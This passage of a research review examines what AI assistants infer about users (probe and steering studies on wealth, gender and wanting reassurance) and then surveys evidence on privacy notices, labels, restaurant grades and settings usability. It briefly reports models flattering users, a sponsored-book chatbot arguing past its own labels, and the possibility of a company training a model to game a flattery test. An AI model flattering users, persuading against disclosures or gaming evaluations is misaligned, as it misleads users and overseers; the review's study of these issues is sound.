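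The Harvard group later found similar representations in several open models. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that editing these representations changed answers in the same way as telling the model about the user directly. As they gradually raised a user's assumed wealth, the model suggested increasingly expensive items. The mattress buyer could ask the same question and get a $400 or a $900 recommendation, depending on a number that no settings page displays.

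### What people made of the display

Nineteen people, most of them highly educated, tried three versions of TalkTuner. One was an ordinary chatbot, one also displayed its guesses about the user, and one also let users change those guesses. After six turns of conversation, the guesses were right 78% of the time. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

Participants strongly wanted to see and adjust the profile, although it made some of them uncomfortable. Their trust in the chatbot rose or fell depending on what the display revealed. This is encouraging because a display that only raised trust would be closer to advertising. But we can't learn much from nineteen educated volunteers about how the public would react.

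A larger experiment gives more reason for doubt. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support. About half of them saw a chart of the chatbot's traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, computed from the model's internal state. They rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and trusted their chatbot somewhat more than the others did (5.60 against 5.13). But they were no more confident that they could predict its unwanted behaviour, revised their instructions no more often, and produced similar chatbots. The chart may have made little difference to these results partly because the task was fairly easy and the chat lasted only ten minutes. Still, a company could increase users' trust by adding such a chart without helping them choose better.

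### Is the probe reading the model or just the text?

TalkTuner's display probes classified the role-played users with 94% to 98% accuracy, which sounds like proof that the model had formed a picture of them. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared them with a much cruder tool, a classifier that counts short sequences in the text of the conversation and never looks inside the model. It scored 92% to 98%. Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the remaining gap it closes:

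share of gap closed = (probe − text alone) / (1 − text alone)

If a probe scores 96% and the text alone gives 95%, the probe has closed only a fifth of the remaining gap to 100%, and the difference could easily be noise. The scores are hard to interpret because language models wrote the practice conversations to reveal the user's attributes, so almost any method would have found those attributes. Garg concludes that these scores neither establish nor rule out that the model has an internal picture of the user.

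The steering results are better evidence, and Garg's analysis doesn't address them. If adding a direction to the model's internal state changes the suggested prices, something along that direction affects the answer, even if "wealth" is only an approximate name for it.

Real people are also harder to classify than role-played ones. Chen and colleagues' probes identified the gender of Reddit commenters with 89.5% accuracy, but conversations with chatbots seem to contain fewer clues. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes trained on such conversations mostly scored below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights small and large groups equally. The researchers also asked a recent model, Kimi K2.6, to guess each user's attributes from the conversation. For most attributes, including age, it did no better than always guessing the most common group.

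A display of what the model infers about a user can be useful even when the inference is wrong, because matching the model's assumptions matters more here than being right about the user. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of accuracy in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. They trained a second model, a decoder, to answer plain-language questions about the internal state of Llama 3.1. To find out what Llama was assuming, they added a request for a made-up obituary or encyclopedia entry about the user and noted which gender it wrote. On real conversations, the decoder matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama directly. The decoder matched Llama's assumption 73% of the time.

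If the model wrongly assumes that a mattress buyer is rich, the display should show "rich", because showing the buyer's true income would hide the model's mistake. The label should say that this is the model's assumption, not a finding about the person. Even with that label, about one reading in four would be wrong at 73% accuracy. Choi and colleagues managed to run this test on real conversations only for gender, and only on the smaller of their two models. For other attributes, they could not find test questions that didn't strongly bias the answer.

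### Guesses that survive correction

Telling the assistant the truth seems an obvious way to correct a wrong guess about a user. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested how well this works in 14,000 simulated conversations with three open models. Some simulated users first said who they were, for example a man or a teenager, and others did not. All of them then asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that stereotypes associate with a particular group.

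When users had not described themselves, the stereotypes shifted the models' guesses, sometimes drastically. After conversations about stereotypically Asian interests, a probe on Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. When users stated their identity, the stereotypes had less effect but could still override what they said. Llama 3.1 retained such statements best of the three models, but its probe still indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where the topics clashed with the user's stated gender.

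Asking the models would not have revealed this. When users asked directly about their own race or gender, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when asked for a story about a festival "from my culture" after a conversation full of stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried steering the models. Steering toward the identity the user had stated worked well, but steering toward "no information" generally did not, and the models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. A button marked "Don't guess my background" could therefore have the opposite effect, while a control that let users enter their actual background would have a better chance of working.

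### Turning off one attribute can leave others

Even if a switch for gender worked, the model could still infer gender from the user's wording, hobbies and topics. *It's How You Ask* (2026) varied both the name at the end of a message and whether the message used wording associated with women or men. A probe could detect the gender of the name with up to 72% accuracy, but the wording affected the answers and the name did not. A user who saw "gender: female" and switched it off might feel protected but still get different answers because of how they write.

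Some of a model's guesses also seem to have little effect on its behaviour. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) examined models' internal estimates of a user's expertise and found that irrelevant details such as race and income shifted them. Only the differences by socioeconomic status showed up in the models' behaviour. Showing users everything a probe can detect would therefore worry them about some guesses that don't affect the model's answers. Before displaying a guess, a company should test whether changing it changes the answers.

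### What the user wants from the answer

Showing users what a model assumes they are asking for may be more useful than showing them demographic labels. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) had models rate whether the writer of a message wanted reassurance, information or practical help, and trained probes on two Llama models to predict the ratings. Steering the models away from assuming that the user wanted validation made their answers less flattering, with little loss in general quality.

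The assumption is often wrong. For messages that implicitly sought reassurance, 94% of people's responses said the writer wanted comfort or encouragement from another person. When people imagined sending the same messages to an AI system, the figure was 58%. The models' ratings were closer to what people expect of each other than of an AI system.

A line reading "Assuming you want reassurance" would be less sensitive than a guess about race, and the user would know at once whether it was right. The controls would still need testing, because their names can differ from their effects. When Cheng and colleagues steered the model toward assuming that the user wanted objectivity, its answers became vaguer and more hedged. They acknowledge that it is still unknown how people would respond to seeing such assumptions.

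### Can seeing the guess do harm?

The closest evidence comes from inferences that a separate tool made from people's written chats, without reading any model's internal state. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences from their own histories and collected ratings of 215 of them. Average comfort was high, at 4.0 out of 5, and curiosity was more common than distress. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she learned that the tool had inferred she might be socially isolated. Comfort averaged 3.17 for inferences that people found intrusive but unsurprising, and 1.74 for those they found both intrusive and surprising.

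Mistaken inferences also made participants uncomfortable. When one participant pasted a job advertisement into a chat, the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about that person. Participants wanted to correct errors like this, but for some accurate, private inferences they wanted to limit who could use them. They were fairly comfortable with the AI company using an inference to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5) and much less comfortable with advertisers using it (2.58). A display that offers only a delete button would work better for correcting errors than for limiting who can use an inference.

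Showing users a guess can create a record that did not exist before. A burglar, a divorce lawyer or an advertising department could do little with a model's internal state, but all of them could use the words "probably low income, possibly isolated" next to an account name. If the company saves those words, its attempt to be open has added to the profile it stores about the user. Someone looking over the user's shoulder could also read them.

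This is a strong argument against compiling a permanent page of guesses about every user, but a weaker one against showing a guess on request. Monteiro and colleagues kept the inferences inside the study's web application during each session and collected only the ones that participants chose to share. An assistant could likewise work out its price assumption when the mattress buyer asks, let the buyer change it for that conversation, and then discard it.

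## Do disclosures change what consumers understand or do?

Researchers have tested many of the notices companies give consumers, from privacy policies to calorie counts. Hardly anyone reads the long ones. Some short ones have changed what people bought, and a few seem to have changed what companies sold, even though most customers paid little attention. The effect of a notice about an assistant's objective would depend on what it contains and when users see it.

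### How much people read

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. An average adult would have needed about half an hour to read its privacy policy and about 16 minutes to read its terms of service. 74% of participants used a "quick join" button to accept the privacy policy without opening it, and the others spent an average of 73 seconds on it. All participants saw the terms of service, spending an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed to them. The terms let NameDrop share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child. Almost all participants (98%) missed these clauses.

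York University's *Service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022) reports a similar result in a follow-up with 500 people aged 50 and over, 77.6% of whom agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. Records of real browsing suggest that people are no more careful outside a study. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites research that tracked over 90,000 American households and found that only one or two in every thousand software shoppers opened a licence agreement.

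Skipping these documents is a sensible use of time. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), estimated how long an American would need to read the policy of every website they visited, once a year:

1,462 websites × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

The estimate of 244 hours a year is about 40 minutes a day. Depending on the assumptions, the total ranged from 181 to 304 hours, and skimming for one answer per policy would still have taken 154 hours. Ben-Shahar (2017), in *The Failure of Transparency*, overstated the estimate when he told the US Congress that it came to 76 days of full-time reading, since 244 hours is about 30 eight-hour days.

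Someone who uses one assistant has fewer documents to get through, but they are longer. The October 2025 Model Spec takes roughly three hours to read, as long as 18 average privacy policies.

An unread document can also give false comfort. *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) cites a survey of Americans who had seen privacy policies on popular websites. Most believed that a link to a policy meant their data was protected. A link marked "How we train our assistant" could similarly reassure people who never tap it.

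### Simpler notices and labels

In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested whether a shorter, clearer notice would help, as it should if length were the main problem. They had a market research firm survey people about risky sexual behaviour, a subject on which most people would want privacy. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, respondents first saw one of six versions of the same privacy notice, which varied in how much they used recommended techniques such as clear titles and concrete examples. A control group saw a blank screen.

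Ben-Shahar and Chilton found that simplifying a notice had little or no effect on what people understood, what they revealed or what rights they thought they had. Respondents were satisfied with the notice, although it allowed the researchers to sell their answers and pass them to insurers. The group that saw a blank screen instead was also satisfied. A short warning box modelled on a food label made no difference. Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that such notices were useless, so he and Chilton circulated a draft of the paper before they had any data.

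People in the experiment had few ways to act on the information. They could withhold answers, but they couldn't take the same survey with a firm that promised to keep the data private.

Patrick Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues had more success with a privacy "nutrition label", a standard table that shows which kinds of data a company collects and how it uses them. In *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), they gave 764 people a full policy, a layered policy (a summary with the full text behind it) or one of three standardized versions, and asked them questions about its contents. People generally found answers faster and more accurately with the standardized versions. The questions gave them a reason to look, whereas Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents just wanted to get on with the survey. A good format helps people who are already looking for information, but it may not prompt others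 to read the policy.

Disclosures can fail to change people's beliefs even when they are read carefully. In an experiment that the Law School also describes, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 people either vague or explicit descriptions of practices such as Google's automated analysis of emails. Participants seem to have read closely, but the level of detail made no measurable difference. Many thought the practice highly intrusive and believed they had agreed to it, even after reading the vague version. They apparently relied on what they already believed about such companies. A user who assumes that every free app favours its advertisers might still believe that about ChatGPT after reading OpenAI's promise.

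Labels also have to be accurate, or they can mislead the people who rely on them. Apple has required privacy labels in its App Store since December 2020, and app developers fill them in themselves. For *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch and colleagues ran 1,687 apps without tapping anything in them and recorded the data they sent. At least 276 of the apps, or 16%, sent data that their labels didn't declare.

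### Privacy ratings beside the price

The best evidence that privacy information can change behaviour comes from shoppers who saw it while comparing products. Tsai and colleagues gave participants money to buy a pack of batteries and a vibrator online with their own credit cards, and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Participants used a search engine that could mark each shop with up to four green boxes. One group learned that the boxes rated the shop's privacy, a second thought the same boxes rated accessibility for disabled people, and a third saw no boxes.

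In INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), 47.4% of battery purchases came from the high-privacy shop when people saw privacy ratings, compared with 5.6% when they saw none. For a vibrator, the figures were 33.3% and 0%. People who could see the ratings paid an average of 59 cents more for batteries from shops with better privacy, a premium of roughly 4% on items that cost about $15 each.

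These results probably overstate what the public would do, because the researchers recruited people who were concerned about privacy. The groups also seem to have been small, since 9 buyers out of 19 would give 47.4%. And the ratings relied on what the shops said about themselves, a weakness that Koch and colleagues later found in Apple's labels. Even so, the experiment shows that some people who would never open a privacy policy will act on a rating if it appears beside the price and a better-rated shop is one click away.

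Kelley, Cranor and Norman Sadeh found something similar for phone apps in *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process* (2013). When they put a short privacy summary on the page where people chose an app, instead of showing it afterward, people were more likely to pick apps that asked for less access to their data.

### Restaurant grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had graded restaurants before, but customers rarely saw the result. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard, reports that the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003. Revenue rose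 by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C.

Supporters of simple disclosure often cited the grades for their health benefit, but that benefit is now in doubt. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the 20% fall did not hold up with better methods and hospital data expanded more than fivefold to cover 1983 to 2009. They point to the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which struck Southern California before the grades appeared. As the outbreak faded, illness in Los Angeles would have fallen relative to the rest of the state even without the grades.

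In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion but narrow it. The decline in Los Angeles is pronounced compared with central and northern California, but not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. A regional outbreak would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the grades had led restaurants in neighbouring counties to improve. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) offers some separate support, describing a study that compared infections in the city and the rest of the state before and after the city introduced grades.

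The dispute is about illness and doesn't settle whether restaurants responded to the grades. The rise in A grades suggests they did, though some of it could be due to inspectors' reluctance to take away a restaurant's A.

### Effects on companies

Research on food labels allows a rough comparison of how customers and companies respond. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 60 studies, Shangguan and colleagues found that labels cut people's calorie intake by 6.6%. In the handful of studies that measured companies' responses, labelled products contained 8.9% less sodium and 64.3% less artificial trans fat. Companies were under other pressure to remove trans fat at the time, so labels may not account for all of that difference. A 2025 Cochrane review of 25 studies on calorie labels alone found a smaller effect on customers, who chose 1.8% fewer calories, or about 11 in a 600-calorie meal.

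When a manufacturer removes an ingredient, every customer benefits, including those who never read the label. Similarly, an AI company that had to publish the weight it gives to thumbs-up clicks might lower that weight before publishing it, and users who never saw the figure would get less flattery.

Voluntary statements can also constrain a company. McDonald and Cranor describe how the US Federal Trade Commission did not require websites to publish a privacy policy, but took action against those that broke a policy they had published. Voluntary schemes can also attract companies that protect users less. In one study that McDonald and Cranor cite, websites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe typically had less protective policies than websites without one.

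### The case against mandated disclosure

Two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, think these successes are rare exceptions. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) examines rules that force a business or professional to give people standard information before a decision. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that such rules address a real problem, since people often face complex choices that the other side knows far more about.

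1. The rules only help people who want to make complex decisions carefully and for themselves. Many people would rather not.
2. Lawmakers have to pick the right facts and stop there. But each new scandal gives them a reason to add something, and they rarely take anything out.
3. Companies have to work out what the rule requires, gather the facts and present them clearly. Even a doctor prescribing aspirin can't easily tell which of its two dozen or so side effects to mention.
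4. People have to notice the information, read it, understand it, remember it and use it well. Asked open-ended questions, patients correctly remember only about a third of the basic information they receive before treatment.
5. Notices compete with one another. A lawmaker considers one at a time, but a consumer faces all of them, so even short ones add up.
6. Simplifying a notice doesn't solve this, because a short account of a complicated matter leaves out things that some people need.
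7. Failed disclosure does harm. It draws attention away from more useful information, helps educated people most, and lets a company defend an unfair contract term by pointing out that the customer received it in writing. Lawmakers may also feel they have dealt with the problem.

The fourth step alone can defeat a well-written notice. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of people get through each of its five stages:

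0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 17%

A notice that appears at the moment of choice removes the need to remember it, which raises the result to 24%.

Ben-Shahar (2014), summarizing the book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." The 2010 article is less absolute, allowing that very simple information can work and citing the Los Angeles grades as an example. But it warns that lawmakers tend to add to a simple disclosure until it is no longer simple, as they have with food labels.

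### Replies to the case

In the review *TMI?*, Bubb (2015) accepts most of the book's evidence but rejects its conclusion. Bubb thinks researchers should test each disclosure separately, without presuming that it will work or fail. Some notices influence people without teaching them much. When Starbucks posted calorie counts, the average purchase had 6% fewer calories. Customers' knowledge of calorie counts did not improve significantly, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition as a reason for their choice.

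Bubb also points out that graphic pictures on cigarette packets make smoking seem riskier to everyone who sees them. In one survey, only 41.5% of smokers underestimated the risk of dying from smoking, so the pictures would have made the other 58.5% less accurate in their beliefs. Regulators can still defend the pictures because they want people to smoke less. For an assistant, it's harder to say which way a notice should push people. A vivid warning about commercial bias would help someone who trusts a retailer's assistant too much, but it would mislead someone whose assistant has no such bias.

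In *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (2014), George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman argue that regulators should design disclosures for inattentive readers, favouring information that is simple, standardized and vivid. They also point out that disclosure can improve the behaviour of the companies that make it, partly because companies may overestimate how closely the public is watching. This weakens the fourth step of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case, which assumes that disclosure works mainly through the people who read it.

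Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe a fuller cycle in *Full Disclosure* (2007). People have to use the information routinely when they make a choice, and the company then has to notice that their choices have changed and respond. The restaurant grades fit this cycle well because diners saw them at the door and owners saw the effect on their revenue.

AI companies could notice such changes even faster because they measure usage so closely. But they could respond by changing the notice instead of the product. If a company tested five wordings and kept the one that lost the fewest users, it could end up with the least informative wording and still comply with a disclosure rule.

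### Tests of disclosures about AI

Few experiments have tested notices about what an AI system is optimizing for, and experiments on related notices have had discouraging results. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy. They labeled it as written by an AI model for some participants, as written by a human expert for others, and left it unlabeled for the rest. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much the argument shifted people's views. That may have been reasonable, since an argument can be sound whether a person or a machine wrote it.

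Knowing that an adviser is selling something is a better reason for caution, but in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, "Sponsored" labels and a warning had no clear effect. In Karny and colleagues' study, a chart of a chatbot's traits made people trust the chatbot more but didn't change how they designed it. None of these experiments let participants switch to a rival chatbot, the choice most like the one Tsai and colleagues gave their shoppers.

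### Which conditions an assistant's objective can meet

The more successful disclosures were brief, let people compare options, appeared when people were choosing, and came with an alternative people could take.

| Disclosure | Brief | Comparable | At the moment of choice | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NameDrop's terms | No | No | Yes | Not joining | 98% missed the worst clauses |
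| Warning box before a survey | Yes | No | Yes | Withholding answers | Little or no effect |
| Privacy ratings in search results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Another shop | 47.4% chose high privacy, against 5.6% |
| Restaurant grades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Another restaurant | Higher scores; health effect disputed |
| "Sponsored" labels in a persuasive chat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Another book | No clear effect |

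The last row shows that meeting these conditions isn't always enough. The e-book chatbot went on praising the books it had labelled, whereas diners in Los Angeles saw a restaurant's C grade without anyone there arguing that it didn't matter. An assistant's fluent arguments may weaken the effect of its own label.

Some facts about an assistant's objective suit this kind of disclosure much better than others. A retailer that instructs its assistant to favour the retailer's own products can disclose this in one sentence. The information matters at the moment of purchase, and someone buying a mattress can respond by checking another shop. But nobody seems to have tested such a notice.

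Letter grades based on measured behaviour could help people choose between assistants. When Huang and colleagues tested for flattery and engagement hooks, one leading model broke their requirements about twice as often as another, and grades could show that difference. But most people rarely choose an assistant, and a grade could be out of date after the next update. A company might also train its model to pass the test. If the test counted every kind word as flattery, the model could earn an A by being cold to people who needed encouragement.

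The weights on training signals and the return rates that managers watch are a poor fit for a notice in the chat. An ordinary user can't tell whether a weight of 0.2 on thumbs-up clicks is high, and can't change it. Publishing such figures would mainly help researchers, journalists and regulators, whose attention could lead the company to change them, and a chat notice would add little to that.

### What a ten-second notice would cost

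At McDonald and Cranor's reading speed of 250 words a minute, ten seconds is enough for about 42 words. That is less than half the length of the average Miranda warning, which American police read to suspects. If a user starts five conversations a day and reads the notice each time, the cost is:

5 × 365 × 10 seconds = 18,250 seconds ≈ 5 hours a year

This is about five hours a year per person, or about a fiftieth of the time needed to read every website's privacy policy. But if 500 million people did it, the total would be about 2.5 billion hours a year. By comparison, American taxpayers spent 3.4 billion hours on their federal income taxes in 2000.

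Few people would spend those five hours. They would soon start dismissing the notice unread, which would take less time but leave them uninformed. A company could instead show the notice only when a commission or a shop's instruction affects a recommendation. If that happened twice a month, reading the notice would take four minutes a year, and users would have fewer chances to form a habit of ignoring it.

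## Do people find, understand and use settings?

A notice about an assistant is most useful if people can act on it, and often all they can do is change a setting. Suppose the mattress buyer wants ChatGPT to stop using last spring's remark about a tight budget. The buyer has to know that memory has settings, find them, work out which one applies and bother to change it, and the setting then has to work. Much of the evidence about these steps comes from social media, where people have had such settings for longer.

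### Knowing that a setting exists

Charnsethikul, Zunquti and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Social Media Privacy*, surveyed 541 users of six platforms. They showed each participant screenshots of common privacy settings on a platform they used, and 80% had never seen at least one of those settings. Two-thirds had a degree and all regularly took online surveys, so the general public may well know less.

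People are also poor at guessing which settings exist. Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, asked 75 people which of 35 Facebook settings existed, when 24 were real and 11 were invented. The average participant got 23 right, one fewer than they would have got by saying that every setting existed. Most assumed that Facebook had no settings for personalized ads. Confident participants were no more accurate than hesitant ones.

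### Finding it

Charnsethikul and colleagues also asked people to look for the settings on their own phones, for about two minutes each, and rate how hard they were to find. The setting most like an assistant's is the one for personalized ads, which all six platforms turn on by default.

| Platform | Taps to reach the ad setting | Had never seen it | Wanted more privacy than the default | Found it hard to locate |
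|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5 | 41% | 80% | 73% |
| Instagram | 5 | 54% | 64% | 77% |
| LinkedIn | 4 | 67% | 70% | 58% |
| X | 4 | 35% | 73% | 35% |
| TikTok | 3 | 46% | 62% | 33% |
| Snapchat | 3 | 37% | 68% | 38% |

People had the most trouble finding the setting on the two platforms where it was five taps away. But it takes four taps to reach on both LinkedIn and X, and it was much harder to find on LinkedIn, so labels and menus probably matter as well as the number of taps. The true figures could be somewhat worse, because some people who thought they had found the setting had found a different one.

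People who have found a setting once may not find it again after a redesign. Facebook redesigned its notification page while Hsu and colleagues were interviewing 36 users in 2019. People took an average of 34 seconds to turn off message sounds on the old page and 73 seconds on the new one. They scanned the new page for "sound" or "messages", but Facebook had put the setting under "Browser". OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory since 2024, so someone who learned to use the original list of memories may have to learn how to manage memory again.

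### Choosing the right one

In the same interviews, nine people picked the wrong setting when asked to stop ads based on their Facebook profile. Four of them turned off "Ads Based on Data from Partners", which covers information from other companies. One thought the search box on the help page was for sending Facebook a personal request to delete their history.

Ten people who were asked to permanently delete their account chose temporary deactivation instead, and eight of them believed this would delete the account. Four participants saw a newer version of the page with the two options side by side, and none of them made this mistake. That is a small sample, but putting similar options together is easy to try.

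Someone who picks the wrong setting may stop looking for the right one, and so end up worse off than someone who finds nothing. The same can happen when a setting does less than its name suggests. Sitra, a Finnish public innovation fund, publishes instructions for turning off recommendations on eight social media services, and warns that doing so won't stop the services from collecting data about users or profiling them. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" could mislead the mattress buyer in the same way.

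### Staying with the default

Even people who know what a setting does often leave it alone. *When and why defaults influence decisions*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default increased how often people chose it by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 35% and 65% of people choosing it. Results varied a lot, and in two studies the default made people less likely to choose the option. Defaults tended to have a larger effect when people took them as a recommendation or as something they already had.

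Both conditions could apply to an assistant's memory. A new user may assume OpenAI turned memory on because it is the sensible choice, and a long-standing user would lose something by turning it off.

In Charnsethikul and colleagues' survey, 92% of people wanted at least one setting to be more private than its default. This is good evidence that the defaults don't match what people say they want, but people gave up nothing by saying so. Most users also lose little by turning off personalized ads. With an assistant's memory turned off, a user with a bad back has to explain it again every time it matters, so people may be more willing to accept memory being on by default.

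The effort a control takes also affects whether people use it. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, gave volunteers a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, and the button took one. The foundation's *Meager and inadequate* reports that people with the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people without it. A few very active users made these averages unreliable, and the difference was not statistically significant. When Mozilla left out everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates fell to 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and the difference became significant. Excluding people based on the behaviour being measured can distort a comparison, but the ratio was about the same both times. People with the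 button did not watch fewer videos.

### Using a control that does little

Mozilla Foundation's *Does this button work?* reports on a 2022 study that mainly tested whether YouTube's controls work. The study covered 22,722 participants and 567,880,195 videos. Mozilla randomly assigned people who installed its extension to groups. In four of the groups, pressing "Stop Recommending" sent YouTube one of YouTube's own feedback signals, such as a dislike, while in a control group it sent nothing.

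Mozilla then compared each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, and a machine-learning model trained on their judgments assessed the rest. If the new video was too similar to the rejected one, Mozilla counted it as a bad recommendation. Deccan Herald's *YouTube's dislike button rarely shifts recommendations, researchers say* gives the reduction in bad recommendations for each control, and the last column is calculated from those figures.

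| YouTube control | Reduction in unwanted recommendations | Left out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

Bad recommendations were fairly rare, at about 2.3% of the pairs in the control group, so even a perfect button would have removed only about one recommendation in 43. They could still be upsetting, since some people who rejected war footage later got more of it. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of what people don't want. Someone who rejects a political video may object to its topic, its presenter or just its tone, and YouTube can't tell which from a click.

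"Don't recommend channel" is easier to judge because its label describes a specific result. Videos from the rejected channel fell from about 0.4% of later recommendations to 0.1%, so the button stopped most of these recommendations but not all. Mozilla couldn't rule out that some of the remaining ones appeared because people had gone back to the channel through a search, but it doubted that this explained them all.

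These results are four years old and may not describe YouTube's controls today. In late 2024, Reviglio and Fabbri's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* reported that most feedback buttons on social media were still hard to find, that some appeared in the app but not on the website, and that it was unclear what the buttons changed. Reviglio and Fabbri called for independent audits.

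A setting can also be temporary. LinkedIn has a quick way to sort the feed by date, but Sitra's guide describes that choice as temporary and gives separate steps for a permanent one. According to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026), a Dutch court has ruled against Meta in a case where campaigners complained, among other things, that Facebook and Instagram restored the feed based on profiling at the start of every session.

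It is harder to tell whether an assistant's setting has worked. A person who blocks a YouTube channel can see whether it comes back. If the mattress buyer turns memory off and the assistant still recommends a $400 mattress, the setting may have failed, or $400 may just be a common price.

### Feeling in control

When people can't easily check whether a control works, they may feel better for having it even if it does nothing. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people settings for a social media feed. Some settings worked, and others changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

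*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Vaccaro co-wrote, suggests that a company would gain little by exploiting this with a switch that does nothing and then reporting that satisfaction rose. In the experiment, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that selected posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that showed a random selection, and others had a different button or no setting.

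In the 2018 study, a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. This time, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points. People who moved a slider, real or fake, were probably slightly more satisfied, but most people didn't touch theirs. Follow-up tests with 123 Twitter users, which copied more of the original method, also found only a small effect.

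The later result deserves more weight because its main sample was drawn to represent the US population. It also fits with *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, which reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In these experiments, having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

The self-blame is perhaps more worrying with assistants. If the mattress buyer tells ChatGPT to forget the budget and the next answer still favours cheap mattresses, the buyer may think they worded the request badly and keep rewording it instead of reporting a fault.

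### How many people choose feeds without profiling

The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. The platforms know how many people have chosen it, but there don't appear to be any published figures.

The best substitute is a survey, *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024), which asked 6,217 people in six countries how they would like their social media feeds to work.

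| Preferred feed | Share |
|---|---|
| Based on what they had watched or read before | 37.8% |
| Based on the choices of similar users | 18.1% |
| Not personalized, with content in random order | 19.4% |
| Don't know | 24.7% |

About a quarter of those who gave a preference chose the feed without personalization. That feed was in random order, which some people may have disliked more than the lack of personalization. A newest-first feed of friends' posts, which also needs no profile, might have been more popular. People in Germany, the only EU country in the survey, were the most likely to reject personalization. People who knew more about how platforms use algorithms to recommend content were also slightly more likely to reject it.

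The survey measured what people said they would choose, and actual use could be much lower. People might try a feed without personalization and be bored by it, or they might never find it. EDRi (2026), an association of European digital rights groups, has filed a complaint that YouTube makes its non-personalized feed counter-intuitive and difficult to reach.

Researchers may be able to get the real uptake figures from platforms. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explains that the DSA lets vetted researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights. *Data Access for Recommender Systems Research*, from the European Commission's research service, encourages specialists in recommender systems to use this right, which covers data that platforms keep private. To request uptake figures, researchers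 would have to connect them to a systemic risk.

### What people think ChatGPT's memory is

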